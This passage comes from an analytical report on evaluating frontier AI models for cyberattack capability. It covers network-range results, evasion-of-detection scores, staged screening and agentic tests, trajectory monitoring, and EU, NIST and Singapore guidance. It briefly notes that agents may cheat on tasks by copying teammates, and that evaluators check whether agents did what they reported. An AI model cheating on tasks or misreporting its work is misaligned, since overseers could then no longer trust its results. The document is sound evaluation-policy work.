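The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the range required. This is right about ability, but the result could overstate how well the models would attack well-defended companies, where staff respond and an attacker usually starts outside. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol could understate its ability, since the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

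Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, suggest why a test of the whole network was worth running. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100% and 85%. These gaps are small compared with eleven successes against none on the whole network, but small differences can grow over a long chain of steps. A model that succeeded at each of 20 steps 85% of the time, with no retries, would finish the chain only about 4% of the time. The individual tasks were also too easy to show how much better GPT-6 Astra was, because it scored 100% on them.

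The same report gives a reason not to overinterpret Zero Energy. On tasks that required evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. This was GPT-6 Astra's weakest result of the three, on the ability that matters most when defenders are present. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and the institute may mean different things by "hardened", so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

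The wording matters because OpenAI uses it in its safety framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. It also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are good evidence that the models can devise and carry out an attack on their own, but less direct evidence about targets that people are defending.

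At the median price of $168 per run, the twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $2,000 in total, whereas the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Most of the effort in such a test goes into the environment, and the models solved this one the first time the institute used it. An attacker mostly pays for the runs. For the separate purpose of protecting model weights, the EU Code describes a serious non-state attacker as equivalent to about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could afford thousands of runs, so a test with a tight budget could badly underestimate what the group could do with the model.

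### When to run which test

An evaluator can save money by starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when there is a reason to. The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a reason, because a developer close to a launch may otherwise be tempted to explain away a worrying result.

| Stage | When to start | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions to the model alone | At set points in training and after any change to the weights | Scores exceed those of a model already judged safe |
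| Coupled tests | Before release, if the hazard depends on action or feedback; after a worrying screening result; when tools, harness or compute change | The agent succeeds, or the evaluator can't rule out that it would with more effort |
| Monitoring | From first use, including use inside the company | An incident, a near miss or a new kind of use |

Suppose a developer wants to check 50 versions of a model during training. At two cents per question, a screening test of 1,000 questions costs $20, or $1,000 for all 50 versions. Song and colleagues reported a cost of $1.19 per agent task, so a set of 500 tasks would cost about $600, or about $30,000 for all 50 versions. The developer can screen every version and run the agent tasks only on those whose screening scores have risen.

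Screening is a reasonable way to decide when to run a coupled test and how thorough to make it, but a poor reason to skip one when the hazard depends on action. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.2 was much better at judging actions than at carrying them out, and the reverse could be true of another model. If the hazard is mainly a matter of knowledge, questions alone may be enough unless the developer plans to give the model laboratory tools or other ways to act.

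Screening also can't detect a risk that comes from outside the model. If a developer adds a web browser or triples the token budget, the model's answers to questions without tools will stay the same, so such changes have to trigger a coupled test directly. Putting the model to work in a team should also trigger one, since agents that rarely cheat alone may copy a teammate that does.

A trigger shouldn't require proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI set out further steps for Astra before its release, while testing was still under way, because preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Acting when a danger can't be ruled out is a sensible standard for coupled tests, since failures in them are often weaker evidence than successes. The evaluator might then improve the harness, raise the budget or add defenders, depending on which uncertainty matters most to the decision.

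Monitoring covers combinations that nobody thought to test, and it can start before public release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring complete trajectories, including the model's written reasoning, and requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Complete trajectories matter because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless.

Monitoring may find a problem only after someone has been harmed, and it depends on access to the system. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw a feature. A developer that has published the weights must rely on public evidence, such as software repositories and known malware, and can't recall the model. Open-weight models therefore need more testing with their tools and environment before release.

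### What official bodies ask for

The EU Code has a similar structure. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI law. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement. The Code's safety chapter covers models, not AI systems as such, but it calls for risk assessments to include the system architecture, other software and computing resources that a developer can reasonably foresee people using with the model.

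Signatories run lighter tests, which may be automated, at predefined trigger points based on time, training compute, user access or new tools, among other things. Before release, they carry out a full assessment. Its evaluations have to match both how likely attackers would elicit the model's capabilities and how the model is expected to be used. Expected use includes integrations that are planned or under consideration for the model. It also includes known integrations of similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer therefore can't test only its own chatbot if it knows that customers run similar models as coding agents and can't rule out that use.

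Evaluators also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix bugs that would lower the score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design and debug them. The UK institute ran its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, but only after months of work on the range.

Developers can also use benchmarks to formally classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk. The model must score no higher than an accepted reference model on benchmarks of both general and risk-specific ability. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. The extra conditions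 matter because benchmark scores alone wouldn't show that the new model will have more powerful tools.

After release, signatories monitor the model, including within any AI systems they provide themselves. They must update their risk report if there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include access to additional tools, more compute during use, a material change in how systems use the model, and serious incidents. If a developer's deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must complete the full assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, developers also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code doesn't specify how many harnesses a developer must try, so the number will depend largely on what the AI Office accepts as state-of-the-art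 elicitation.

NIST's guidance in the United States is narrower, covering only automated benchmarks. An organisation that follows it would still need other methods to answer questions about human users or human defenders, because an automated benchmark can at most simulate them.

Singapore AISI advises people who test a finished system in a particular setting to access it the way its users do and to reproduce its memory, tools and filters, while isolating the test from live services. It also advises them to measure how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself, and to check whether the agent did what it reported doing. The institute suggests setting pass marks by first naming some failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. For the rest, evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar system or a person doing the same job. If the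 system does badly, the institute recommends testing its components separately to find out which one to fix.

Following this advice makes tests more realistic but their results harder to compare, as Singapore AISI acknowledges. A bank's test of its own customer-service agent may predict very well what will happen to that bank's customers, but another bank with different tools and rules can't easily use the score. The institute lists comparability of results among the open problems and calls for shared reporting standards.
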